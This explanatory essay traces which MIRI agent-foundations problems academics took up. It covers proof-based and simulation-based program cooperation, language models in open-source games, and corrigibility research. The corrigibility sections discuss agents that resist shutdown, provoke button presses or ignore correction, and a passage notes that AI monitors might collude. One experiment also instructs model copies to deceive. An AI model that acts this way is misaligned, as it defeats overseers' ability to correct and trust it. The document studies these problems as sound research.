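# Which agent foundations problems academic computer scientists adopted and which they ignored

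## The problems, who posed them, and how adoption can be measured

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an agent that is part of the world it acts in would ideally reason, make decisions and trust itself. An agent here is anything that picks actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The subject developed largely outside universities, on the discussion site LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's researchers expected machines to overtake people in general reasoning, and they wanted a theory of such machines before anyone built them.

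Of these problems, university computer scientists later wrote about cooperation between programs, the incentives of artificial agents, choices by agents that forget, and reasoning with limited computation. They wrote very little about agents that build their own successors, what would have happened if a fixed program had acted differently, and whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its goals. People have attributed the difference to tractability, publishability, earlier academic roots, and money.

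### MIRI's list and its later regrouping

Most later discussion refers to the list of questions in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which groups them under headings. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of ideal general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave for ideal chess play in 1950. Shannon described a search through the tree of moves that nobody could run in full, but that explained why practical shortcuts worked.

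On world-models, they asked what ideal learning is for an agent that is part of the world it is learning about. In the standard idealization, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, the predictor is outside the world and receives one bit at a time. They also asked how an agent can keep its goal when its theory of the world changes. An agent told to make diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms, may come to model the world in quantum terms, and then has to find the atoms in its new model.

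A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, but to choose well it has to evaluate the actions it will not take. Under the heading of decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a rule for constructing the hypothetical cases in which it takes them.

They illustrated logical uncertainty with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this person's uncertainty, since it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

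Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how an agent can trust a smarter successor that it builds. The agent cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because an agent that could do so would be as smart as the successor. It could instead try to reason that the successor thinks as it does, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's is therefore sound too. Results in logic going back to Gödel show that formal systems that reason this way are inconsistent.

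Error tolerance covers agents that accept correction. In the toy case, the task is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, but give it no reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. Another heading, value specification, covers how a machine could learn what people want. It plays little part in the comparison between adopted and neglected problems.

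Soares and Fallenstein chose these topics by looking for problems that were tractable, "uncrowded", specific to safe design, and too risky to leave to future machines. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, mainly because an active academic community was already working on it. Because they selected problems that universities were not working on, the scarcity of academic work around 2014 is no evidence that academics had considered a problem and rejected it. Tractability was Soares and Fallenstein's own judgment, and they thought progress likely but were less sure that anyone could solve the problems completely.

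Five years later, MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019) reorganized the material in *Embedded Agency*, which they call "largely a refactoring" of the earlier agenda. The paper contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, is made of the same stuff, and may meet copies of herself in it. The paper sorts her difficulties into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (handing a goal to a successor or helper) and subsystem alignment (keeping an agent's own parts from working against it). Only subsystem alignment has no counterpart among the 2014 headings.

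The presentation of the problems did change. Demski and Garrabrant present the questions as an intellectual puzzle and deny that each one corresponds to a particular way a future AI system might fail, though they add that curiosity is not their ultimate reason for the work. So a later academic paper may leave safety in the background without departing from MIRI's own practice.

### Seven problems in plain words

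Seven problems run through the comparison. The first four are the ones academics took up.

- *Cooperation between programs.* Two players each hand their decision to a program, and each program can read the other before it acts. Rival shops that publish their pricing rules in advance are in roughly this position, since each can write a rule that depends on the other's.
- *Incentives.* The task is to work out from a description of an agent's situation, before it has done anything, what it stands to gain by influencing. A contractor on an hourly rate has a reason to work slowly, and a reader of the contract can see this without watching the contractor.
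- *Imperfect recall.* An agent has to choose well although it has forgotten something it once knew, perhaps even whether it has faced this very choice before. Someone standing over a bottle of pills, unable to remember whether she has taken today's, has the problem in its domestic form.
- *Bounded rationality.* The question is what counts as good reasoning when time or memory runs out before the calculation does. A shopper who guesses that the basket comes to about forty dollars is uncertain about a sum that arithmetic has already fixed, and some guesses are still better than others.
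- *Tiling agents.* An agent that builds a successor needs grounds for trusting it, and the successor needs the same grounds for trusting the one after, without end. The founder of a family firm faces this when she writes the rule by which every future director will pick the next.
- *Logical counterfactuals.* A fixed program will do one thing, and to choose sensibly it must consider what would follow if it did another, which its own code rules out. A customer can wonder what the cash register would have charged had seven eights been 54, and it is unclear which other sums she should change along with that one.
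- *Reflective stability.* An agent has this property if, able to rewrite itself, it would choose to keep its goals and its way of deciding. A man who sets his alarm for six every night and resets it to eight every morning lacks it.

The fit between these problems and MIRI's lists is looser for the adopted ones than for the neglected ones.

| Problem | Heading in Soares and Fallenstein | Group in Demski and Garrabrant |
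|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between programs | Decision theory | Decision theory |
| Incentives | Error tolerance | Robust delegation |
| Imperfect recall | None | Embedded world-models (nearest match: reasoning about copies of oneself) |
| Bounded rationality | Logical uncertainty (one part of it) | Embedded world-models |
| Tiling agents | Vingean reflection | Robust delegation |
| Logical counterfactuals | Decision theory | Decision theory |
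| Reflective stability | Vingean reflection, error tolerance | Robust delegation |

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and two theories of choice

Several of these literatures use the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose has a red cap but prefers blue. Each would most like to have both caps, and each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

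| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Other numbers produce the same dilemma as long as the four payoffs stay in the same order. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), for instance, gives the lone defector 5 instead of 4.

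Now suppose the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike. Philosophers disagree about this case. An evidential decision theorist weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, whatever the reason for the connection. If the twins make the same choice with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. A causal decision theorist counts only what the act would bring about. One twin's choice has no effect on the other's, so the chance *q* that the other cooperates is the same either way. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 3*q* + 1, so defecting is always better by one point.

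The same split appears in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses at length. A chooser can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Causal theorists still take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. When critics object that one-boxers end up richer, causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* credits Steven Brams (1975) and David Lewis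 (1979) with noticing that the prisoner's dilemma between similar players closely resembles Newcomb's problem.

Soares and Fallenstein disagree with the causal theorist when the opponent is an exact copy, and they are interested in logical counterfactuals largely because they want a rule that gets this case right and also covers near-copies. This dispute doesn't arise with programs that read each other. A player's choice of program causally affects what the opponent does, because the opponent's program reads it, so an ordinary game theorist can look for Nash equilibria among programs without taking any view on Newcomb's problem.

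### What a computer science department rewards

Academics write for hiring and promotion committees as well as for one another. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, guidance from the Computing Research Association (CRA), Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) tell these committees that refereed conferences are the field's primary place of publication, on a par with journals or preferred to them, and that acceptance rates can fall below 20 percent. CRA's 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, already described conference papers as the preferred form. Under Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, the department sends the 2025 guidance to the college's tenure committee with each candidate's file.

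None of this guidance ranks a theorem above an essay. The preference for theorems probably enters through refereeing. A program committee that rejects four papers in five looks for something it can check, such as a proof or an experiment, and for an account of how the result extends earlier papers. Oesterheld's note provides both by proving that four cooperative programs from earlier papers cooperate with one another under a stated condition. By contrast, the 2014 agenda's question about correctable agents is what sort of reasoning would reflect an agent's being incomplete and possibly flawed. A doctoral student could work on that question for years without knowing whether she had answered it.

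Amato and colleagues also warn that comparing raw paper counts across subfields is misleading, because students in some areas publish two or three papers in a whole doctorate, while students in others publish several a year. They treat industry grants and gifts to universities as a form of validation, which makes it harder to separate the effect of money from the effect of prestige.

### Signs of adoption

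Here, a problem counts as adopted if university researchers have published refereed work on it and others who did not pose it have continued that work. Three signs point to adoption: refereed papers with university authors, a laboratory or research agenda that names the problem, and follow-up work by newcomers. The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, names some of the problems. Follow-up by newcomers is the strongest evidence, because one enthusiast with a university post can produce the other two signs alone.

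Research on cooperation between programs is an example of follow-up. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz and five co-authors, came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and describes programs that cooperate based on proofs about each other. In November 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues in a group led from ETH Zürich, settled a question that earlier work on such programs had left open, with proofs checked by computer. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) thanks Davide Grossi of the University of Groningen for introducing its authors to computational game theory, a strong sign that they were new to the field.

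University conferences and papers from outside MIRI can also be mistaken for adoption. Carnegie Mellon hosted conferences on agent foundations in March 2025 and March 2026. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* listed reflective stability among its proposed topics, and Iliad's *Announcing*, the organizer's call for the 2026 meeting, gave an expected attendance of about 35. Such a gathering shows that a community exists, but it involves no referees and need not include anyone new. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently, so a paper without MIRI's name on it may still come from the people who posed the problem.

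A more serious difficulty is that academics had studied some of the "adopted" problems before MIRI did. Oesterheld traces the simplest cooperative program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else, to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein described it again in 1998, and so did Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, in the paper that gave program equilibrium its name. MIRI contributed the version based on proofs, so strictly speaking only work on that version is adoption from MIRI. The rest continues research that academics began. Bounded rationality is older still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a forerunner in John Nash's comments on an experiment of 1950, where he doubted that people could reason backward through a hundred-move game. Soares and Fallenstein themselves trace the assignment of probabilities to logical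 sentences to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. But logical counterfactuals also have an academic past, in philosophers' work on Newcomb's problem, so such a past can't be enough by itself for computer scientists to adopt a problem, though it may matter which department the earlier work came from.

Each kind of evidence about why academics adopted some problems and ignored others has limits. A published paper shows that somebody thought a problem was worth the effort and, if the venue has referees, that the referees agreed. A lack of papers is ambiguous, because researchers may never have tried the problem, may have tried and failed, or may have studied it under a different name. Expert reviews, such as those that outside specialists wrote on MIRI papers in 2016, give the specialists' reasons in their own words, but a reviewer is judging the paper and may think poorly of it while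 finding the problem interesting. Grant records give amounts and often the funder's reasoning, but they can't show whether researchers took up a topic because of the money or were already working on it.

Paired comparisons come closest to an experiment. If two problems use the same mathematics and academics took up only one, the difficulty of the technique probably doesn't explain why. But there are few such pairs, and the problems in each pair also differ in date, authors and audience. Stated purposes, the reasons authors give in their introductions, are evidence of whether academics kept the concern with safety when they took up a problem. They are also the easiest evidence to misread, since an author may play the safety motive up for a funder or down for a referee.

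## Published work on cooperation between programs that read each other

When MIRI published its agenda in 2014, economists and computer scientists had been writing about games between programs for thirty years. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore imagined players as Turing machines (idealized computers) that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before play begins, though he still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 used the same set-up to get cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 2014 paper from MIRI's workshop, recounts this history and starts from the main weakness of the earlier work.

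### Cooperating with exact copies

McAfee's and Howard's exact-copy program compares the opponent's source code with its own, character by character, and cooperates only if they match. With the same payoffs as before, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

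*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example of where reading another program's code might matter. Two charitable funds have $10,000 each. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning up its own town at 3 units per dollar. If both clean up their towns, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because each also benefits from the other's donation. But if one cleans up its town while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if AI systems with public source code run the funds, each can make its donation depend on the other's code.

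Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper in *Games and Economic Behavior* went beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma by proving a "folk theorem" for program games. He showed that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Work by Lance Fortnow, by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, and by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes extended the theory before 2014.

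These programs cooperate only if their code matches exactly. Both defect if one has an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, tried to make programs respond to what their opponents do instead of how their code looks. Their method searches for actions that are consistent with every program's rule, but there may be several such combinations or none. If each program copies the other, then mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. If one copies and the other does the opposite, nothing is. So the method doesn't always determine what the programs will do.

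### Searching for a proof

The programs in the 2014 paper search for a proof instead of comparing texts. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Patrick LaVictoire, announcing the paper, traced it to discussions of decision theory on LessWrong, and the paper credits its central theorem to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

FairBot's search has no limit, so no real computer could run it as defined. The 2014 authors expected versions with limited proof lengths to work too, and Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, supplied the theorem. Critch wrote the paper at MIRI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version in 2019. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the limited program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof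 of cooperation". Given a limit of *k* characters, it does the following:

1. It reads the opponent's code and forms the statement "this opponent will cooperate with me".
2. It goes through all strings of up to *k* characters and checks whether any of them is a valid proof of that statement.
3. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't.

DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, provided *k* is large enough for it to find a proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because a sound proof system can't prove the false statement that this program will cooperate. For the same reason, no opponent can exploit DUPOC by defecting while it cooperates.

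It's much harder to see what DUPOC does against itself. Each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates, so neither seems able to go first. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who discussed it in small groups for around five minutes. About 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof and the program would defect, but both copies cooperate when *k* is large.

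The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can prove P. (The same theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust its own proofs, which is the Löbian obstacle to tiling agents.) To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

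- The first program's code guarantees that if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
- The second program's code guarantees that if there is a proof of A, then B is true.
- A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so it would make both true.
- The proof system can establish all this by examining the code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
- Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

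Critch's contribution was to keep track of proof lengths. In the theorem, □ₙP means "P has a proof of at most *n* characters", *p*(*k*) is a statement about the number *k*, and *f* is an increasing function that grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of *k*. If the system can prove that □_f(k) *p*(*k*) implies *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some starting point, then there is a threshold above which it can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k*. The logarithm appears because writing down the number *k* takes about log *k* symbols. For DUPOC against itself, *p*(*k*) is "DUPOC cooperates with its copy" and *f*(*k*) is *k*. The premise then holds because DUPOC is designed to cooperate if it finds a short enough proof. The theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold.

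Critch proved that any two programs, even ones that aren't copies, cooperate if each is sure to cooperate whenever a suitably short proof of the other's cooperation exists, provided the limits on proof length are large enough. The programs can be written by different people in different programming languages, which was the main advance over Tennenholtz's version.

The same theorem can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues define CUPOD, a mirror image of DUPOC that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When CUPOD plays a copy of itself, the prediction of defection is self-fulfilling and both copies defect, even though cooperating by default makes CUPOD look friendlier than DUPOC.

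One drawback of FairBot and DUPOC is that they cooperate with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so they get 3 when defecting would get them 4. The 2014 paper's PrudentBot fixes this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It has to look for that second proof in a slightly stronger formal system, or it could not cooperate with itself.

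The other drawback is that the search is slow, since the time needed to search through all strings grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they cooperate within a fraction of a second. The designers can therefore find the proof in advance, but only if they have a good idea of what kind of opponent to expect. Critch and colleagues concede that a faster search handles a smaller variety of opponents.

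### Simulating the opponent

A program could also just run its opponent and see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another simulation and neither program ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small amount of randomness. His program works as follows:

1. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates without looking at the opponent.
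2. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, giving it its own source code as the opponent to read.
3. It then does whatever the simulated opponent did.

When two copies meet, each simulation has a chance *e* of stopping the chain. With *e* at 0.01, the chain is 100 programs long on average, and it ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates and every program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

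Now suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p*. It receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it can't behave well in one and badly in the other. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates with probability *q* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, the opponent's expected score is

3*pq* + (1 − *p*)(4*q* + 1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* − *p*.

Substituting for *q* gives

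1 + 3*e* + *p*(2 − 3*e*).

This rises with *p* as long as *e* is below 2/3, so the opponent's best choice is to cooperate all the time. At *e* = 0.01, an opponent that always defects gets 1.03 and one that always cooperates gets 3.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The program uses a simulation of its opponent in place of the previous round. He also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for games played once. Safety researchers had already discussed online a related program that consults a reflective oracle instead of running the simulation itself.

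Simulation is simpler than searching for proofs, but it offers less protection. Oesterheld's program cooperates 1% of the time even with an opponent that always defects, so its average payoff against that opponent is 0.99 instead of 1. Like FairBot, it also cooperates with unconditional cooperators. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (February 2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, still discussed ways to avoid this. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer generalized the approach in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), which studies the outcomes that simulating programs can sustain.

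### Ten open problems and a computer-checked answer

Critch and colleagues posed ten open problems, several of which are about what happens when one short program plays another. The third is what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but couldn't prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, which suggests that the two must take opposite actions. But the swap doesn't change the part of the program that checks proofs, so this symmetry argument had a gap.

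In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system that treats the two actions alike, whereas the 2022 paper had left the choice of system open. Their system's axioms state that one action stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. Exchanging the actions throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so the searches of DUPOC and CUPOD either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would be cooperating with a defector, which it never does. So both fail, and by default DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

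They made progress on three of the other problems.

| Problem from 2022 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| CUPOD against a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will too" | Depends on an open question about the lengths of proofs |
| DUPOC against a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect" | Both defect |
| Whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proof length | It does |

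The second row also revealed a mistake in the 2022 paper, which had the "if I cooperate, you will defect" program cooperating with an unconditional cooperator. A proof of that sentence would make the program defect, which would make the sentence true because its "if" part would be false. By Löb's theorem, when the program's limit is large, it finds such a proof and defects against everyone.

The third row is only a partial success, because the limited PrudentBot exists but nobody knows whether it cooperates with its own copy. That depends on whether the proof system can show, in about *n* symbols, that the system itself has no contradiction shorter than about *n* symbols. The original PrudentBot avoided a similar difficulty by using a stronger system, but the only option for a program with a length limit is a larger limit.

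Duclaux and colleagues checked all of this in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The code runs to about 159,000 lines and took about two months to develop. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

They also simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which the programs that scored above average became more common. When programs could read each other fully, every population reached full cooperation. They then varied how much information each program got about its opponent, from 0 (none) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). For programs that required 80% confidence that they were facing a suitable partner, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 0.47, and every population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that required 50% confidence needed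 only 0.14. I wouldn't read much into the exact numbers, which depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about the unresolved matches.

Several recent papers, including this one, also discuss how to prevent such cooperation, since AI systems assigned to check one another might collude instead.

### Language models as programmers and players

Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington had language models read and write them.

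The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies by their names. Models did worse on programs that involve chance, which would include Oesterheld's.

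They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy could see its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the two new programs played ten rounds. The researchers told some copies to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies did not substantially outscore their opponents. This is weak evidence about program equilibrium, though, because ordinary reciprocity can produce cooperation in a game repeated over ten rounds even if neither program reads the other's code.

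In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a player's code as a best response to the opponent's code, using game scores and software tests as feedback. The method worked on simple coordination games and on a grid world where agents gather food together. Players in coordination games mostly want the same thing, so the experiment doesn't test whether code reading can overcome a temptation to defect.

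*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways other than reading code to get selfish players to cooperate. It tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games with a similar conflict, over more than 50,000 decisions. The table gives the average payoff on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the better-scoring models became more common.

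| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation: new partners each round, with records of past play | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repetition: the same partner each round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation: players may hand their choice to a third party with a public plan | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% | 100% |

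In theory, each of these arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, so the differences in results come from how the models handled them. The lower reputation figure is for the version that gave players more information, including the records of their partners' earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues didn't include programs that read each other. Mediation is the closest arrangement, because the mediator follows a published rule that depends on who has signed up. Its strong result suggests that language models can use conditional commitments, at least when someone else carries them out.

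### Who wrote this work and where it appeared

Work that predates the safety agenda, including the folk theorems, appeared mainly in journals of game theory and decision theory. University researchers have been slower to take up MIRI's addition, cooperation by proof.

The 2014 paper appeared at a workshop of AAAI, a large general AI conference. Critch published his theorem in a leading logic journal, but he wrote it at MIRI. He later moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell joined him for the 2022 paper. Duclaux and colleagues still cite that paper as a preprint four years later. Several reviewers of earlier drafts thought such results required special programming languages, according to Critch and colleagues, who reject that view. The Zürich work, a preprint from November 2026, is the most substantial continuation by people who didn't pose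 the problem.

Research on programs that simulate each other was easier to publish in academic venues. Oesterheld's article came out in *Theory and Decision*, the journal that had published Howard thirty years earlier. He then worked with Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon, and the two published on programs and simulation at two major AI conferences, AAAI (2023 and 2025) and IJCAI (2023). These are refereed papers from a university, but they aren't fully independent of the safety community. Emery Cooper, for example, began the 2025 paper while working for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that also republishes Oesterheld's article.

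Some of these papers share authors, so there are fewer separate groups than papers. Conitzer also co-wrote *CoopEval*, and Zhijing Jin co-wrote both *CoopEval* and the Zürich paper.

It probably helped that program games fit ordinary game theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this a limitation because the analysis covers only the people who choose the programs, and they would like a theory of how the agent itself should reason. That question motivated the 2014 paper, which came out of an interest in alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory.

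The clearest sign of wider interest is that two language-model projects overlapped in 2025. Lin and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, the University of Waterloo and other institutions, were preparing their manuscript when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's Washington paper appeared at NeurIPS. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner were the first to use language models as interpreters of each other's programs, and decided not to submit that version of their manuscript to a conference.

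## Published work on the incentives of artificial agents

Economists wrote about programs that read each other long before MIRI did. Academic work on whether an artificial agent would let people correct it is more recent, and much of it starts from a MIRI paper. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction, because it will usually achieve more of its current goal if it stays switched on and keeps that goal. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was a co-author, as MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced, so a university researcher helped pose the problem from the start.

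### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues studied the same toy case as MIRI's 2014 agenda: an agent that should shut down when a button is pressed but have no reason to prevent or cause the button press. They also wanted the agent to build only subagents and successors that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal. They looked for a utility function (the numerical score the agent tries to maximize) that would meet all these requirements.

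The obvious method is to use the normal score if nobody presses the button, and to give a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. If the reward is too low, the agent will pay to prevent a press. If it is too high, the agent will pay to cause one, perhaps by doing harm until its programmers react. Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same score either way. Let U_N be the normal score and U_S the score for shutting down. If someone presses the button after the agent takes action *a*, the agent gets U_S plus

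*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*].

Every action is then worth E[U_N | no press, *a*], and the agent won't give up any utility merely to change the chance of a press. But it also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the coin has landed heads whenever the button stays unpressed, so the agent builds the arm.

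It is harder to ensure that the systems an agent builds also obey shutdown commands. An agent that writes software for construction machines, for example, won't make them obey if doing so takes any effort, because it plans only for the case where no command comes. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements and called the problem "wide-open". MIRI's research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* put building a framework first, on the grounds that existing AI tools weren't good enough to study the question.

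### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a model that changes the agent's objective. In it, a robot tries to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

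Suppose the robot believes that its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.
- Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 3.2 by waiting, which is the expected loss that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. By waiting, the robot can use the human's judgment of the plan without losing anything.

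Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability *h*. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *h*) − 0.4 × 8 × *h* = 6 − 9.2*h*,

which is more than 2.8 only if *h* is below about 35%. The limit drops quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 95%, acting is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9*h*, so it stops waiting at an error rate of about 4%. A robot that is certain will wait only for a human who never errs.

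Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for the robot's incentive to wait when its beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive is σ²*r* − |μ|*c*, where *r* is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with the plan's value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. They think the robot should sometimes refuse to wait. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful.

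Other researchers soon extended the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg, Everitt, Hutter and two others, allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings that MIRI supported. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the original as a special case of a longer interaction, in which the agent learns from rewards when to ask.

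### Objections to the off-switch result

The most serious objection is that the robot may be confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about its goal wouldn't make an agent correctable. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction. The agent would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist being stopped from drugging people. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) developed the point for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the Berkeley group's general model of a robot that learns a human's goals while serving them. An agent that starts with the wrong beliefs about human preferences may ignore the command that would correct it.

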